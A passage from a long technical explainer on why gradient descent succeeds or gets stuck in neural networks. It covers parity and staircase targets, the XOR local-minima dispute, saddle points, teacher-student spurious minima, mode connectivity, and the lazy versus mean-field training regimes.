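The construction also uses one example per step, because Gaussian elimination needs the individual equations and averaging the gradient over a large batch mixes them together. Abbe and Sandon prove that if each step includes a tiny amount of random noise and the number of steps isn't exponential, gradient descent on the full average fails on large parities from any starting weights, including those in their construction. For random starting weights, they conjecture that both single-example and full-average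 gradient descent fail on functions that have almost no correlation with a random network, even without noise.

A proof that gradient descent can't learn something has to specify the batch size, the precision and the starting weights. Building Gaussian elimination into the starting weights doesn't remove the practical obstacle for ordinary networks, because anyone who can do that could run the algorithm directly.

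### Targets with easier structure

Many functions contain a simple part that gradient descent can learn first. One example is x1 + x1·x2 + x1·x2·x3, where each input is +1 or −1. Training can find x1 early because the first term correlates with that single input. Each later term then adds only one input to the term before it. The parity x1·x2·x3 alone has no single-input term to learn first. Emmanuel Abbe and colleagues introduced this structure as the staircase property. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) describes it as necessary and nearly sufficient for stochastic gradient descent to learn functions of a few inputs with two-layer networks.

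For continuous inputs, theorists often study single-index targets, which depend on the inputs only through one weighted sum z. How hard a target is to learn depends on an exponent s, the lowest degree of a polynomial in z that correlates with the output or with some transformation of it. *Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?* (2026) considers sums in which only k of the d inputs have nonzero weights, with k well below √d. A gradient-based method that also perturbs the network's weights learns the sum's weights, up to scale, from about k^s examples, ignoring logarithmic factors. This matches the lower bound for statistical-query algorithms, which use averages over the data instead of individual examples. With a million inputs, of which 100 matter, k^s is 10,000 for s = 2 and a million for s = 3.

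*Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit* (2025) covers targets that depend on several weighted sums of the inputs, and doesn't require most inputs to be irrelevant. For these targets, the number of examples needed for efficient learning grows as d^(s/2), with an extended definition of s. Almost all common targets of this type have an s of at most 2, so the number of examples needs to grow only in proportion to the number of inputs. But *The Generative Leap* (2025), which establishes this rate with a method other than gradient descent, notes that the constant factor could grow exponentially with the number of sums.

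The distribution of the inputs also matters, and independent random bits are an especially hard case. *Learning with Shallow Neural Networks on Cluster-Structured Features* (2026) studies a target that is a parity of three hidden variables, with inputs that form clusters reflecting those variables. A ReLU network with 1,000 hidden units needed nearly the same number of examples at every input dimension tested from 200 upwards. Natural data also contain many correlated inputs, which may make hidden structure easier to find. Barak and colleagues leave open how often tasks such as language processing and writing programs contain searches that resemble parity.

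## Why do small networks get stuck where larger ones do not?

In the 1990s, researchers disagreed about whether a network with seven weights has any spurious local minima when trained on XOR, a function that is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The training set has only four examples, but small networks often had trouble learning them, and many authors blamed local minima.

### The XOR dispute

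The seven-weight network has one hidden sigmoid unit, and its two inputs also connect directly to the output unit. Sprinkhuizen-Kuyper and Boers showed in *Classification of all Stationary Points on a Neural Network Error Surface* that this network has no local minima, although Lisboa and Perantonis had suggested in 1991 that it did. The settings with zero error form a three-dimensional region of the seven-dimensional weight space, and every other point with zero gradient is a saddle point. The journal version, *The Error Surface of the Simplest XOR Network* (1996), concludes that training reaches a correct solution with probability one.

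A saddle point is easy to mistake for a local minimum. Sprinkhuizen-Kuyper and Boers plotted the error near one saddle point against each weight separately, and the curves made it look like a local minimum. The error there falls only when several weights change together in the right proportions.

They also started training exactly at the saddle point where all the weights are zero. Training on the total error of the four examples made no progress, because the four gradients cancel there. Training on one example at a time escaped and reached almost zero error.

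Another popular XOR network has two hidden units, no direct connections from inputs to output, and nine weights. Bland (1998), in *Learning XOR*, reported that this network's error surface has exactly sixteen minima, all correct solutions, and that many earlier authors were wrong to claim otherwise. Hamey, in *XOR has no local minima*, also concluded that the supposed local minima don't exist.

Part of the disagreement was about definitions and rounding. In some regions of the weight space, a hidden unit's output is so close to 0 or 1 for several examples that its gradient is almost zero. A downhill path leads from every finite weight setting to zero error, but rounding can prevent a computer with limited precision from following it. Fewer "local minima" therefore appear in experiments with higher precision.

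Coetzee and Stonick, in *488 Solutions to the XOR Problem*, found far more saddle points than local minima even in small networks. Mehta, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *The Loss Surface of XOR Artificial Neural Networks*, mapped the loss surfaces of XOR networks of several sizes with tools that chemists use for the energy landscapes of molecules. The number of minima grew rapidly with network size, and the number of saddle points grew even faster, so if larger networks are easier to train, the reason is not that they have fewer minima.

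### The saddle-point argument

Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues argued in *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization* (2014) that saddle points are the main obstacle to training in high dimensions. A critical point, where the gradient is zero, is a minimum if the loss curves upwards in every direction. For a network with N weights, this means that all N eigenvalues of the Hessian are positive. If the sign of each eigenvalue were an independent coin flip, the probability of this would be 2^−N, which is a quarter for two weights and about one in 10^30 for 100 weights.

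In a random symmetric matrix, all-positive eigenvalues are rarer still, because the eigenvalues tend to spread out on both sides of zero. The eigenvalues of a 2-by-2 matrix are

u ± √(v² + c²)

where u is the average of the two diagonal entries, v is half their difference and c is the off-diagonal entry. In the standard random model, u, v and c are independent and have the same Gaussian distribution. Both eigenvalues are positive if u is larger than √(v² + c²), which means that the point (u, v, c) lies inside a cone with a half-angle of 45 degrees. This cone covers 14.6% of all directions, compared with 25% for two coin flips. David Dean and Satya Majumdar showed in 2006 that for large N the probability falls roughly as e^(−0.27·N²). For 100 weights that is less than one in 10^1,000.

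Some weight settings in a large network must be the best, even though these odds, taken literally, would leave it with practically no minima. Alan Bray and David Dean explained in 2007 why minima still exist on a random surface. The Hessian's eigenvalues at a critical point form a semicircular distribution whose centre depends on the loss. Many of the eigenvalues are negative when the loss is high, but all are positive near the lowest possible loss. Almost all local minima are therefore nearly as good as the global minimum, and critical points with a much higher loss are almost certainly saddle points.

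Gradient descent can be slow to leave a saddle point, as in the two-weight network. Near the saddle, each step multiplies the displacement along a direction with eigenvalue λ by

1 − learning rate × λ

With a learning rate of 0.1 and λ = −1, the displacement grows tenfold in about 25 steps. With λ = −0.001, the same growth takes about 23,000 steps, and the loss hardly changes for most of that time, so the run appears to be stuck in a minimum.

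Newton's method is drawn towards saddle points. It divides each component of the gradient by the corresponding eigenvalue, so a negative eigenvalue reverses the step in that direction. Dauphin and colleagues proposed dividing by the eigenvalue's absolute value instead, which speeds up movement in the slow directions without reversing any.

An experiment tested the theory on small networks with one hidden layer, trained on shrunken images of handwritten digits and everyday objects. It used Newton's method to locate the critical points. As predicted, critical points with a higher loss had a larger share of negative eigenvalues. However, the eigenvalues didn't follow the semicircle exactly, and many were close to zero. The results therefore support the general trend but not the exact probabilities.

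### Why the analogy with random surfaces is weak

The weights and the training data determine a network's Hessian, so its entries aren't independent random numbers. In the two-weight network, for example, the diagonal entries are squares, which can't be negative. If a coin flip decided the sign of each eigenvalue, a quarter of the critical points would be maxima, but the network has none.

The argument also relies on counting critical points, but training doesn't end at a random one. Gradient descent moves away from saddle points and towards minima, so most runs can end in bad minima even if there are only a few of them.

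Anna Choromanska and colleagues tried in 2015 to derive the random surface from the network itself. The output of a ReLU network is a sum over all paths from an input to the output. Each path contributes its input multiplied by the weights along the path, or zero if any unit on the path is inactive. With enough simplifying assumptions, the loss has the same form as the energy of a spin glass, a physics model of a magnet whose atoms interact with random strengths. In large spin glasses, nearly all local minima lie in a narrow band just above the lowest energy.

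One of the assumptions is that whether a path is active doesn't depend on the input, although the input determines which ReLU units are active. Another is that different paths carry independent inputs. A network with ten inputs, two hidden layers of ten units and one output has 1,000 paths, but they share ten inputs and 210 multipliers. Petzka and Sminchisescu (2018), in *Non-attracting Regions of Local Minima in Deep and Wide Neural Networks*, call the assumptions strong and arguably unrealistic. The spin-glass result describes a simplified model, and real networks may behave differently.

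### Teacher and student networks

A more direct approach is to choose a task with a known perfect solution and count how often training misses it. In a teacher-student experiment, a fixed network called the teacher generates the desired outputs, and a second network, the student, learns to reproduce them. Safran and Shamir (2017), in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, used networks of the form

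f(x) = ReLU(w1·x) + … + ReLU(wn·x)

where each unit has its own list of input weights and no bias. The teacher's units pointed in perpendicular directions, and the inputs were Gaussian. The loss was the exact average over all possible inputs, so a shortage of data can't explain any failure.

Researchers trained student networks to match the outputs of teacher networks, running gradient descent from 1,000 random starts for each combination of sizes. When a run stopped at a nonzero loss, a computer program used exact arithmetic to check that a true local minimum lay within a tiny distance of the stopping point. These checks amount to a proof that spurious minima (local minima that are not global) exist for teachers and students of equal size from 6 to 20 units.

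In *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape*, Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli (2026) repeated the experiment with 10,000 starts per combination and explained where the minima come from. Because the inputs are Gaussian, the loss depends only on the lengths of the weight vectors and the angles between them. With 17 student units and 17 teacher units, there are 442 of these numbers, whether the network has 100 inputs or a million. Huang and colleagues derived equations for how these numbers change during training and solved them by computer.

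The table gives the share of runs that ended in a spurious minimum.

| Teacher units | Student units | Safran and Shamir | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 0.3% | 0.9% |
| 10 | 10 | 34.6% | 33.3% |
| 17 | 17 | 89.7% | 86.8% |
| 20 | 20 | 94.0% | 94.8% |
| 10 | 11 | 0.1% | 1.9% |
| 17 | 18 | 20.9% | 36.9% |
| 19 | 20 | 49.1% | 51.5% |

High dimension by itself does not prevent bad minima. From the first row to the fourth, the number of weights in Safran and Shamir's student grows from 36 to 400, yet the failure rate rises from 0.3% to 94%. Giving the student more units than the teacher does help. With at least two extra units, Safran and Shamir found no spurious minima in networks of up to 20 units.

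In this setting, "overparameterised" means that the student has more units than the target function needs, not that it has more weights than training examples. For most real tasks nobody knows how many units the target needs, so it is hard to say how many of a large network's units are spare.

### How a bad minimum holds together

Huang and colleagues found that the final losses of the failed runs cluster at a few levels. Each level corresponds to a different number of anti-aligned student units, meaning units that point away from the teacher unit they should match. When the student and teacher networks each had 17 units, 13% of runs solved the task, 28% ended with one anti-aligned unit, 29% with two and 19% with three.

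One of Safran and Shamir's minima for six units shows how such a state can be stable. If we write the weights as coordinates along the six teacher directions, each unit in a perfect student has weight 1 along its own direction and 0 along the others. At this minimum, the first unit has weight −0.60 along its own direction. The other five are almost right, with 0.99 along their own directions, but each also has 0.31 along the first unit's direction.

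The reason becomes clearer if the ReLU is split into two parts:

ReLU(z) = ½z + ½|z|

Reversing a unit changes z to −z, which leaves the |z| part correct and makes only the linear part wrong. The other five units can correct most of the linear part by shifting their weights towards the missing direction. The six weights along that direction add up to −0.60 + 5 × 0.31, or about 0.94, close to the correct total of 1. If one unit were exactly reversed and the others were perfect, the loss would be 0.5. At this minimum it is 0.025, which is 95% lower.

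The other units' compensation also keeps the first unit where it is. If that unit began to turn round while the others still leaned towards its direction, the total along that direction would become too large. Reaching the correct arrangement requires large changes in all six units, and small steps towards it raise the loss. More anti-aligned units need more compensation, and beyond some number of them the stuck arrangement is no longer stable.

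The activation function matters too. Huang and colleagues found anti-aligned units with the leaky ReLU, which has a small slope for negative totals, but not in the minima they examined for a sigmoidal function. The sigmoidal function is odd, so reversing a unit's weights reverses its entire output and leaves no part correct.

Another variant kept the student's weight vectors perpendicular and equal in length, which rules out this kind of compensation. Training still failed in every run with 17 units, so removing one kind of bad minimum doesn't by itself make a problem easy.

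### What spare units change

Suppose the student is at a bad minimum and we replace one unit with two copies, each with its weights halved. The output stays the same, because 2·ReLU(½z) = ReLU(z), but the two copies can now turn in opposite directions. Safran, Yehudai and Shamir proved in 2021 that splitting a unit can create a direction in which the loss curves downwards, so that the old minimum becomes a saddle point.

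Similarly, Mehta and colleagues describe the trained solutions of smaller XOR networks as points in a larger network's landscape where all the extra unit's weights are zero.

Huang and colleagues tested whether bad minima were stable by adding small random changes to the weights and letting training continue. The student network returned to the same minimum when it had as many units as the teacher, but moved away when it had at least one more.

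For a teacher with 17 units, the runs ended as follows.

| Anti-aligned units at the end | 17 student units | 18 student units | 19 student units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (task solved) | 13.1% | 59.3% | 99.6% |
| 1 | 27.5% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 29.1% | 2.1% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 18.9% | 10.8% | 0.3% |
| 4 | 7.6% | 9.0% | 0% |

Adding one spare unit eliminates the minima that have a single anti-aligned unit, but some minima with two or more remain. In these, the spare unit takes part in the compensation, and the resulting arrangement has no counterpart in the smaller network.

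The exact success rates are uncertain because they differ between the paper's tables. For 18 student units, other tables list 57.5% and 64.2% instead of 59.3%. For 19 units, one lists 77.5% instead of 99.6%. The rate for 17 units is about 13% in all of them, so the benefit of spare units is clear even with the lowest figures. When the output weights were also trained, as in an ordinary network, the success rates were 13%, 68% and 99% for 17, 18 and 19 units.

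Spare units must also be able to shrink. When Huang and colleagues fixed the length of every weight vector, the two spare units in a student network could no longer turn off. The best runs matched all 17 teacher units but still had a loss of about 0.36, because the spare units kept adding to the output.

A fixed number of spare units helps less as the task grows. With one spare unit, the failure rate rises from under 0.1% for an 8-unit teacher to 51.5% for a 19-unit teacher. The experiments don't establish how many spare units a teacher with thousands of units would need.

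Training on random examples doesn't free a stuck network either if the learning rate is small. Huang and colleagues show that training on one fresh example at a time then follows the same course as training on the exact average loss. In the XOR experiment, single examples were enough to move the network off a saddle point, because any push in the right direction grows there. At a true minimum, small pushes die out because the loss rises in every direction.

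### Bad minima at every width

A few spare units help a lot, but a sigmoid network with one hidden layer can have spurious minima even when it has at least as many hidden units as training examples. Ding, Li and Sun (2019) gave an example in *Sub-Optimal Local Minima Exist for Neural Networks with Almost All Non-Linear Activations*, refuting an older theorem that such networks have none.

They originally expected the theorem to extend to many other activation functions. They started with the loss (1 − vw)², which is twice the loss of the two-weight network and has no spurious minima. They then proved that, for a broad class of activation functions, networks with one or two training examples have none either. The proof failed for three examples, and trying to repair it led them to the counterexample.

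The general theorem covers networks of any depth and width, as long as the last hidden layer has at least two units. For smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid and almost any set of training inputs, some choice of desired outputs creates a spurious minimum. The theorem requires the number of examples to be larger than about half the square of the number of values in each input, which for images with 784 pixels means more than 308,504 examples.

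The desired outputs in this theorem are very special, and a tiny change to them might remove the minimum. But Ding and colleagues proved that sigmoid networks with one input and one hidden layer have spurious minima for a range of desired outputs, even with more units than examples.

A small example shows how such minima can exist at every width and still rarely stop a run. Let n ReLU units without biases learn the function |x| from two examples, x = 1 and x = −1, which both have the desired output 1:

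f(x) = ReLU(w1·x) + … + ReLU(wn·x)

The loss is half the squared error, averaged over the two examples. Units with positive weights are active only at x = 1, and units with negative weights only at x = −1. The network fits both examples when the positive weights add up to 1 and the negative ones to −1. But if all the weights are positive and add up to 1, the output at x = −1 is 0, and no small change to the weights affects it. These weights are a spurious local minimum with a loss of 0.25, for every n.

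Larger networks still have bad minima, but training almost never reaches them. If the starting weights are small, gradient descent makes each of them larger without changing its sign, so it fails only if all the weights start with the same sign. If the signs are random, the probability of this is 2^(1−n) for n units, which is one half for 2 units, 1 in 512 for 10 units and 1 in 524,288 for 20 units.

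A path leads from these minima to lower loss without first raising it. With two units, the weights can move from (0.5, 0.5) to (1, 0) without changing the loss. If the second weight then becomes negative, the output at x = −1 starts to rise and the loss falls. Gradient descent doesn't follow this path because the gradient at (0.5, 0.5) is zero. Petzka and Sminchisescu call a connected set of minima with such a path a non-attracting region, an idea that dates back to the dispute over XOR.

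"Non-attracting Regions of Local Minima in Deep and Wide Neural Networks" proves that non-attracting regions with a nonzero loss exist in deep sigmoid networks of any width. It also proves that every spurious minimum belongs to such a region if the network has a layer with at least as many units as training examples and the layers after it never get wider. A path along which the loss never increases leads out of each such region, so the noise of stochastic gradient descent may eventually move the weights out of it.

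Petzka and Sminchisescu conclude that the shape of the loss surface alone can't guarantee that gradient descent succeeds. A proof of success must also use the starting weights, the randomness of the training steps or properties of the data. Such proofs exist for extremely wide networks, in which the weights barely move from their starting values.

### Paths between solutions

Two training runs that start from different random weights usually end at very different settings, even if both networks are accurate. The loss along the straight line between the two settings typically rises far above the loss at either end. In 2018, groups led by Felix Draxler and Timur Garipov independently found curved paths between separately trained image classifiers along which the loss stayed low, a phenomenon called mode connectivity. Garipov's group found that a path with a single bend was often enough.

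Ding and colleagues point out that even if no barriers separate the good solutions, flat local minima with a higher loss can still exist elsewhere. The paths in these experiments also joined only weight settings that successful training had reached.

Part of the barrier on the straight line comes from the order of the units. Swapping two units in a layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change what the network computes. The 17-unit student therefore has 17!, or about 3.6 × 10^14, equally good solutions. A layer of 1,000 units has about 4 × 10^2,567 possible orders.

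In the |x| example with two units, the settings (1, −1) and (−1, 1) differ only in the order of the units. Halfway along the straight line between them, both weights are zero, so the network outputs 0 everywhere and the loss is 0.5. A curved path can lower this barrier but not remove it, because the first weight still has to pass through zero. When it does, the remaining unit can fit only one of the two examples, so the loss is at least 0.25.

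With a third unit, the barrier disappears. The weights can move in straight lines through

(1, −1, 0) → (0, −1, 1) → (−1, 0, 1) → (−1, 1, 0)

and the loss is zero all the way. The spare unit first takes over the work of the first unit, which is then free to replace the second. The second unit finally replaces the spare one. The same extra freedom that turns some bad minima into saddle points also connects good solutions to each other.

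Rahim Entezari and colleagues conjectured in 2021 that the order of the units explains nearly the whole barrier. If the units of one trained network are reordered to match those of another, the loss should stay low along the straight line between them. Samuel Ainsworth and colleagues developed methods for finding such an order in 2022. They removed the barrier between two separately trained residual networks, a common type of image classifier, when the layers were much wider than usual, but a barrier remained in narrower networks.

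Changes other than reordering units also leave a network's function intact. In a ReLU network, doubling a unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing weights doesn't change the output. Transformers allow further changes, such as rotating some internal representations and undoing the rotation in the next layer. Alexander Theus and colleagues reported in 2025 that accounting for these changes gives straight paths with little or no barrier between separately trained transformers, including small language models.

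## What happens to each weight when a network has very many?

Training can substantially change the output of a network with a million units while moving each weight by only about 0.001. In another network of the same size, the weights may change by as much as their starting values. The difference comes mainly from the constant that multiplies the output, and theorists can describe both kinds of training in the limit of infinite width.

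### Many small changes add up

Take a network with one input, n ReLU units and the output

f(x) = (1/√n) · [a1·ReLU(w1·x) + … + an·ReLU(wn·x)]

Each output weight a is randomly set to +1 or −1 and then stays fixed. The input weights w start as independent Gaussian numbers of typical size 1, and gradient descent trains them. Because the terms have random signs, their sum grows only like √n, so the factor 1/√n keeps the starting output moderate in size for every n.

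Suppose the output at x = 1 has to rise by 0.5. About half of the units have a positive weight and are therefore active at x = 1. Gradient descent raises the active weights with a = +1 and lowers those with a = −1, all by the same distance δ. Each of these n/2 changes raises the output by δ/√n, so

rise in output = (n/2) · δ/√n = δ·√n/2

Setting this change in output equal to 0.5 gives δ = 1/√n, so each active weight moves by 0.1 in a network of 100 units and by 0.001 in a network of a million. In the larger network, each active unit adds only a millionth to the output, but half a million of them add in the same direction, so the total change is 0.5.

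This calculation assumes that active units stay active. A unit switches off if its weight falls to zero, but in the million-unit network only 0.08% of the active weights start within 0.001 of zero. In the 100-unit network, 8% start within 0.1 of zero. A smooth activation function has no such switch, but its curvature adds an error of roughly δ²/√n per unit. The total error over n units is roughly 1/√n, which also approaches zero as the network gets wider.

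In lazy training, a term Lénaïc Chizat and colleagues introduced in 2019, each weight barely changes, and the network behaves like a model that is linear in its weights. Deep networks can train this way too. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) showed in *Neural Tangent Kernel* that each hidden unit's output changes less as the layers get wider, but the combined change remains large enough for the lower layers to contribute to learning.

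Lazy training can happen with only two weights. If the network w2·w1·x starts at w1 = 10 and w2 = 0, it reaches the correct product of 1 at about w1 = 10.0005 and w2 = 0.1. Since w1 barely changes, training in effect fits only w2. If both weights start at 0.5, by contrast, each doubles to 1. Width makes lazy training possible even when every weight starts at an ordinary size.

### The linearised network and its kernel

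If the weights hardly move, one can replace the network by its linear approximation around the starting weights:

f_lin(x) = f0(x) + sum over all weights of (derivative of f0(x) for that weight) × (change in that weight)

Here f0 is the network before training. The linearised network is linear in its weights but can still be a complicated function of x. Its squared loss is convex in the weights, possibly with flat directions, so every local minimum is a global minimum and there are no saddle points. *Neural Tangents* (2019), which presents a software library for infinitely wide networks, credits Jaehoon Lee and colleagues with showing that wide networks follow this approximation during training.

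The weights can now drop out of the description altogether. Suppose there are N training examples and the network's output on example j is too high by e_j. One step of gradient descent changes each weight by

−learning rate × sum over examples of e_j × (derivative of f(x_j) for that weight)

To find the effect on the output at some input x, multiply each weight's change by the derivative of f(x) for that weight and add up:

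change in f(x) = −learning rate × [e_1·K(x, x_1) + … + e_N·K(x, x_N)]

where

K(x, x′) = sum over all weights of (derivative of f(x)) × (derivative of f(x′))

This K is the neural tangent kernel, which Jacot and colleagues defined and named. It measures how strongly a correction at x′ also changes the output at x. In the linearised network the derivatives are constants, so K never changes, and every step adds multiples of the same N functions to the output. When the training loss reaches zero, the network computes

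f(x) = f0(x) + c_1·K(x, x_1) + … + c_N·K(x, x_N)

with coefficients c that make it fit every example. This is the formula of kernel regression, a much older method that predicts from a weighted sum of similarities to the training examples.

In a real network, the kernel K depends on the weights, which start at random and change during training. Jacot and colleagues proved that in the limit of infinitely wide layers, every random start gives the same kernel, and the kernel stays constant over any fixed training time. Their proof assumes a smooth activation function. For ReLU networks, *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* (2019) proves that a sufficiently wide network, fully trained with squared loss, makes nearly the same prediction as kernel regression at any given input.

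For a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units and fixed output weights, *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks* (2019) gives the limiting kernel explicitly. If two inputs have length 1 and the angle between them is θ (in radians), then

K = cos θ · (π − θ) / (2π)

The factor (π − θ)/(2π) is the share of units active for both inputs. K is 1/2 for identical inputs, 1/6 when the angle between them is 60 degrees, and 0 when it is 90 degrees.

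We can calculate predictions without training a network or examining its weights. If we ignore the network's starting output, and two training inputs are 60 degrees apart with desired output 1, both coefficients must be 1.5, because 1.5 × (1/2 + 1/6) = 1. For a new input halfway between the two, K is 0.361 with each, and the prediction is 1.08. For an input 60 degrees from one training input and 120 degrees from the other, the prediction is only 0.125.

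The kernel also determines how fast training goes. In this example, the part of the error that both training points share shrinks twice as fast as the difference between their errors, because the corresponding eigenvalues of the two-by-two table of K values are 2/3 and 1/3. Jacot and colleagues suggest that such differences in speed are a reason to stop training early, before the network fits the patterns it learns most slowly, which may be mostly noise.

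### Proofs that training reaches zero loss

Theorists used the lazy regime to produce the first general proofs that gradient descent can train nonlinear networks to zero loss. In these proofs, "overparameterised" means that the network is very wide compared with the number of training examples.

Du, Poczós and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, studied the ReLU network above with any number of inputs. They assume that every input has length 1, that no two inputs are parallel, and that the desired outputs are bounded. Let λ be the smallest eigenvalue of the table of limiting K values for the N training inputs, which these assumptions make positive. As long as the kernel stays close to its starting value, the error shrinks exponentially. The errors then die out before any unit's weights have moved further than about

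N / (λ·√n)

The kernel in turn stays close to its starting value if few units switch on or off, which holds if no unit moves further than about λ/N². Both conditions are satisfied together if

N / (λ·√n) < λ/N², or n > N⁶/λ⁴

Constants and the allowed probability of failure add further factors. For 1,000 examples, N⁶ is 10^18, and dividing by λ⁴ multiplies this by at least 16, because λ is at most 1/2.

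The proof shows that a setting of the weights with zero loss lies close to a random start and that gradient descent reaches it without leaving the neighbourhood, so it doesn't have to rule out spurious minima.

Du and colleagues also trained networks of different widths on 1,000 random inputs with random labels. Wider networks reduced the loss faster, fewer of their units switched on or off, and the largest movement of any unit was smaller. Random labels have no pattern that could carry over to new inputs, so the experiment, like the theorem, concerns only fitting the training set.

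*A Convergence Theory for Deep Learning via Over-Parameterization* (Allen-Zhu, Li and Song, 2018) extended the result to deep ReLU networks, including convolutional and residual ones, and to stochastic gradient descent. The proof assumes that any two inputs are at least a distance φ apart, and that the width exceeds a polynomial in the number of examples, the number of layers and 1/φ. The loss is then almost convex near the starting weights, in the sense that its gradient is large wherever the loss is large.

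*An Improved Analysis of Training Over-parameterized Deep Neural Networks* (Zou and Gu, 2019) lowered the required width for a network with L hidden layers from N^24·L^12/φ^8 to N^8·L^12/φ^4. For residual networks with smooth activation functions, *Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima of Deep Neural Networks* (Du, Lee and colleagues, 2018) required a width that grows as N^4. For shallow networks, *Subquadratic Overparameterization for Shallow Neural Networks* (2021) lowered the width to roughly N, provided the number of inputs is at least about √N.

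| Result | Network | Growth of the width with N | Width for 1,000 examples, other factors ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | One hidden layer, ReLU | N^6 | 10^18 |
| Allen-Zhu and colleagues | Deep, ReLU | N^24 | 10^72 |
| Zou and Gu | Deep, ReLU | N^8 | 10^24 |
| Du and colleagues | Residual, smooth activation | N^4 | 10^12 |
| *Subquadratic Overparameterization for Shallow Neural Networks* | Shallow, smooth activation | N | 1,000 |

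The rows are only roughly comparable, because some results measure the difficulty of the data by an eigenvalue and others by the distance φ. The eigenvalue can shrink as the number of examples grows. When Zou and Gu rewrite the N^6 condition in terms of φ, it becomes N^14.

Allen-Zhu and colleagues admit that their polynomials may be too large to apply in practice, and attribute most of the size to a worst-case treatment of the kink in the ReLU. Later proofs suggest that the method of proof caused the enormous widths. *Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima for Generalizable Deep Neural Networks* (Kawaguchi and Huang, 2019) requires a total number of weights that grows only linearly with the number of examples, N. For classification, *Polylogarithmic width suffices for gradient descent to achieve arbitrarily small test error* (Ji and Telgarsky, 2019) requires a width that grows only as a power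 of log N. This result also covers accuracy on new data, but it depends on how well the limiting kernel separates the classes, so it is much weaker for random labels than for real ones.

These theorems show that training a network of realistic size can succeed without its weights moving far. Only experiments can show whether the weights of real networks do stay close to their starting values.

### Dividing by n instead of √n

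Now replace the factor 1/√n in the one-input network with 1/n:

f(x) = (1/n) · [a1·ReLU(w1·x) + … + an·ReLU(wn·x)]

For the same rise of 0.5 at x = 1, the calculation becomes

(n/2) · δ/n = δ/2 = 0.5

so δ = 1 whatever the width. The weights now have to move as far as their own typical starting size. About 68% of the active weights start below 1, so most of those that gradient descent lowers would reach zero on the way and switch their units off. The remaining weights would have to move further still, and the linear approximation fails. This is the rich regime, in which training substantially changes what the hidden units respond to.

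The factor 1/n also reduces the starting output to order 1/√n, so an infinitely wide network initially outputs zero for every input. Each weight's derivative contains the same factor, so the learning rate must grow in proportion to n; otherwise, wider networks would train more slowly.

The output is now an average over the units, so it depends only on what fraction of them has which weights. During training, the change in a unit's weights depends on their current values and on the network's errors on the training examples, and those errors depend only on the same fractions. Theorists can therefore track the distribution of weights across units instead of each unit, much as a weather model tracks the density of air instead of each molecule. In the limit of infinite width, this distribution obeys a partial differential equation. This is called a mean-field limit, a term from physics for systems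 in which each particle responds only to the average of all the others.

A single unit has very little effect on the output in either regime. Deleting one of a million units changes the output by about 0.001 with the factor 1/√n and by about a millionth with 1/n. Each weight therefore has even less influence in the rich regime, which uses 1/n, although it changes a lot during training.

The squared loss is convex as a function of the distribution of units, because mixing two populations half and half averages their outputs, and the loss of an average is at most the average of the losses. But gradient descent moves each unit in small steps and can't mix populations, so convexity alone doesn't prove that training succeeds. A broad starting population helps. For example, the network that learned |x| got stuck only if all its weights started with the same sign, which can't happen in an infinite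 random population.

Du and colleagues objected in 2018 that the mean-field results of the time covered only one hidden layer and might need exponentially many units. In *Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Multi-Layer ResNets with Homogeneous Activation Functions*, Li (2021) proved that gradient descent converges to a global minimum for deep residual networks in the mean-field limit. The proof needs a condition on how a unit's output grows with its weights. In one version, the output must quadruple when all the weights double, as it does for a ReLU unit with incoming and outgoing weights. The paper also gives the width and depth at which the limit becomes a good approximation.

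### One multiplier, two kinds of training

Both factors are special cases of

f(x) = (α/n) · [a1·ReLU(w1·x) + … + an·ReLU(wn·x)]

where α = 1 gives the mean-field network and α = √n gives the lazy one. By the same calculation as before, changing the output by a moderate amount requires each weight to move by roughly 1/α. A network of ordinary width can therefore train in either way, depending on α.

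Chizat and colleagues demonstrated this in 2019, and Simon and colleagues reproduced the experiment. A student network with 200 units learned from a teacher with three units. Each input was a pair of numbers, so each student unit's input weights could be plotted as a point in the plane. With α = 0.1, the weights grew considerably and gathered around the three directions of the teacher's units. With α = 30, they hardly moved, even though the loss fell. The usual 1/√n factor corresponds to α = √200, or about 14, so the second network was about twice as lazy as that factor would make it.

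### Which regime describes practice?

A lazy network can need far more examples because it can't adapt its kernel to the task. One example is learning the staircase target x1 + x1·x2 + x1·x2·x3, hidden among 50 inputs that are each +1 or −1. The 19,600 possible products of three inputs are parities, so they behave like perpendicular axes of length 1. After N examples, a lazy network that started with zero output can only compute weighted sums of the N functions K(x, x_j). When the axes are projected onto the space of these sums, their squared lengths add up to at most N, so on average the network can capture at most N/19,600 of each product's squared length.

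The kernel of an ordinary fully connected network depends only on the lengths of the input vectors and the angle between them, so it treats all triples of input variables alike. The average over triples therefore also applies to x1·x2·x3. With 50 input variables and 1,000 random examples, the lazy network typically captures at most 5% of that term, however well it fits the training set. Capturing half of it takes at least 9,800 examples, or about 83 million with 1,000 input variables.

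In the rich regime, training can enlarge the weights on x1 first, then those on x2 and x3, and ignore the rest. Simon and colleagues cite several proofs that nonlinear networks need fewer examples than kernel methods when the target depends on a few hidden directions in the data. They conclude that estimates of how much data real networks need are often too high when based on linearised networks. Allen-Zhu and colleagues also cite a follow-up result on three-layer residual networks that no kernel method can match.

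The lazy regime still matters in practice. A common rule for random starting weights shrinks them in proportion to 1/√width, and theorists reached the lazy limit by letting the width grow under this rule. To keep a network learning features as it gets wider, people have to adjust the size of its starting weights and its learning rates. The same adjustments let them reuse a small network's hyperparameters in a larger one.

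Simon and colleagues also cite recent evidence that fine-tuning language models is nearly linear in the weights. Fine-tuning starts from pretrained weights, so its kernel consists of derivatives of a network that has already learned useful features. Such a kernel doesn't treat all inputs alike, so the counting argument above doesn't apply to it. Near-linear fine-tuning is therefore compatible with pretraining in the rich regime, and this combination seems to fit the evidence so far best. Even if a linear approximation works around pretrained weights, the same approximation around random weights might not have produced the model.

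### Finite networks as approximations to infinite ones

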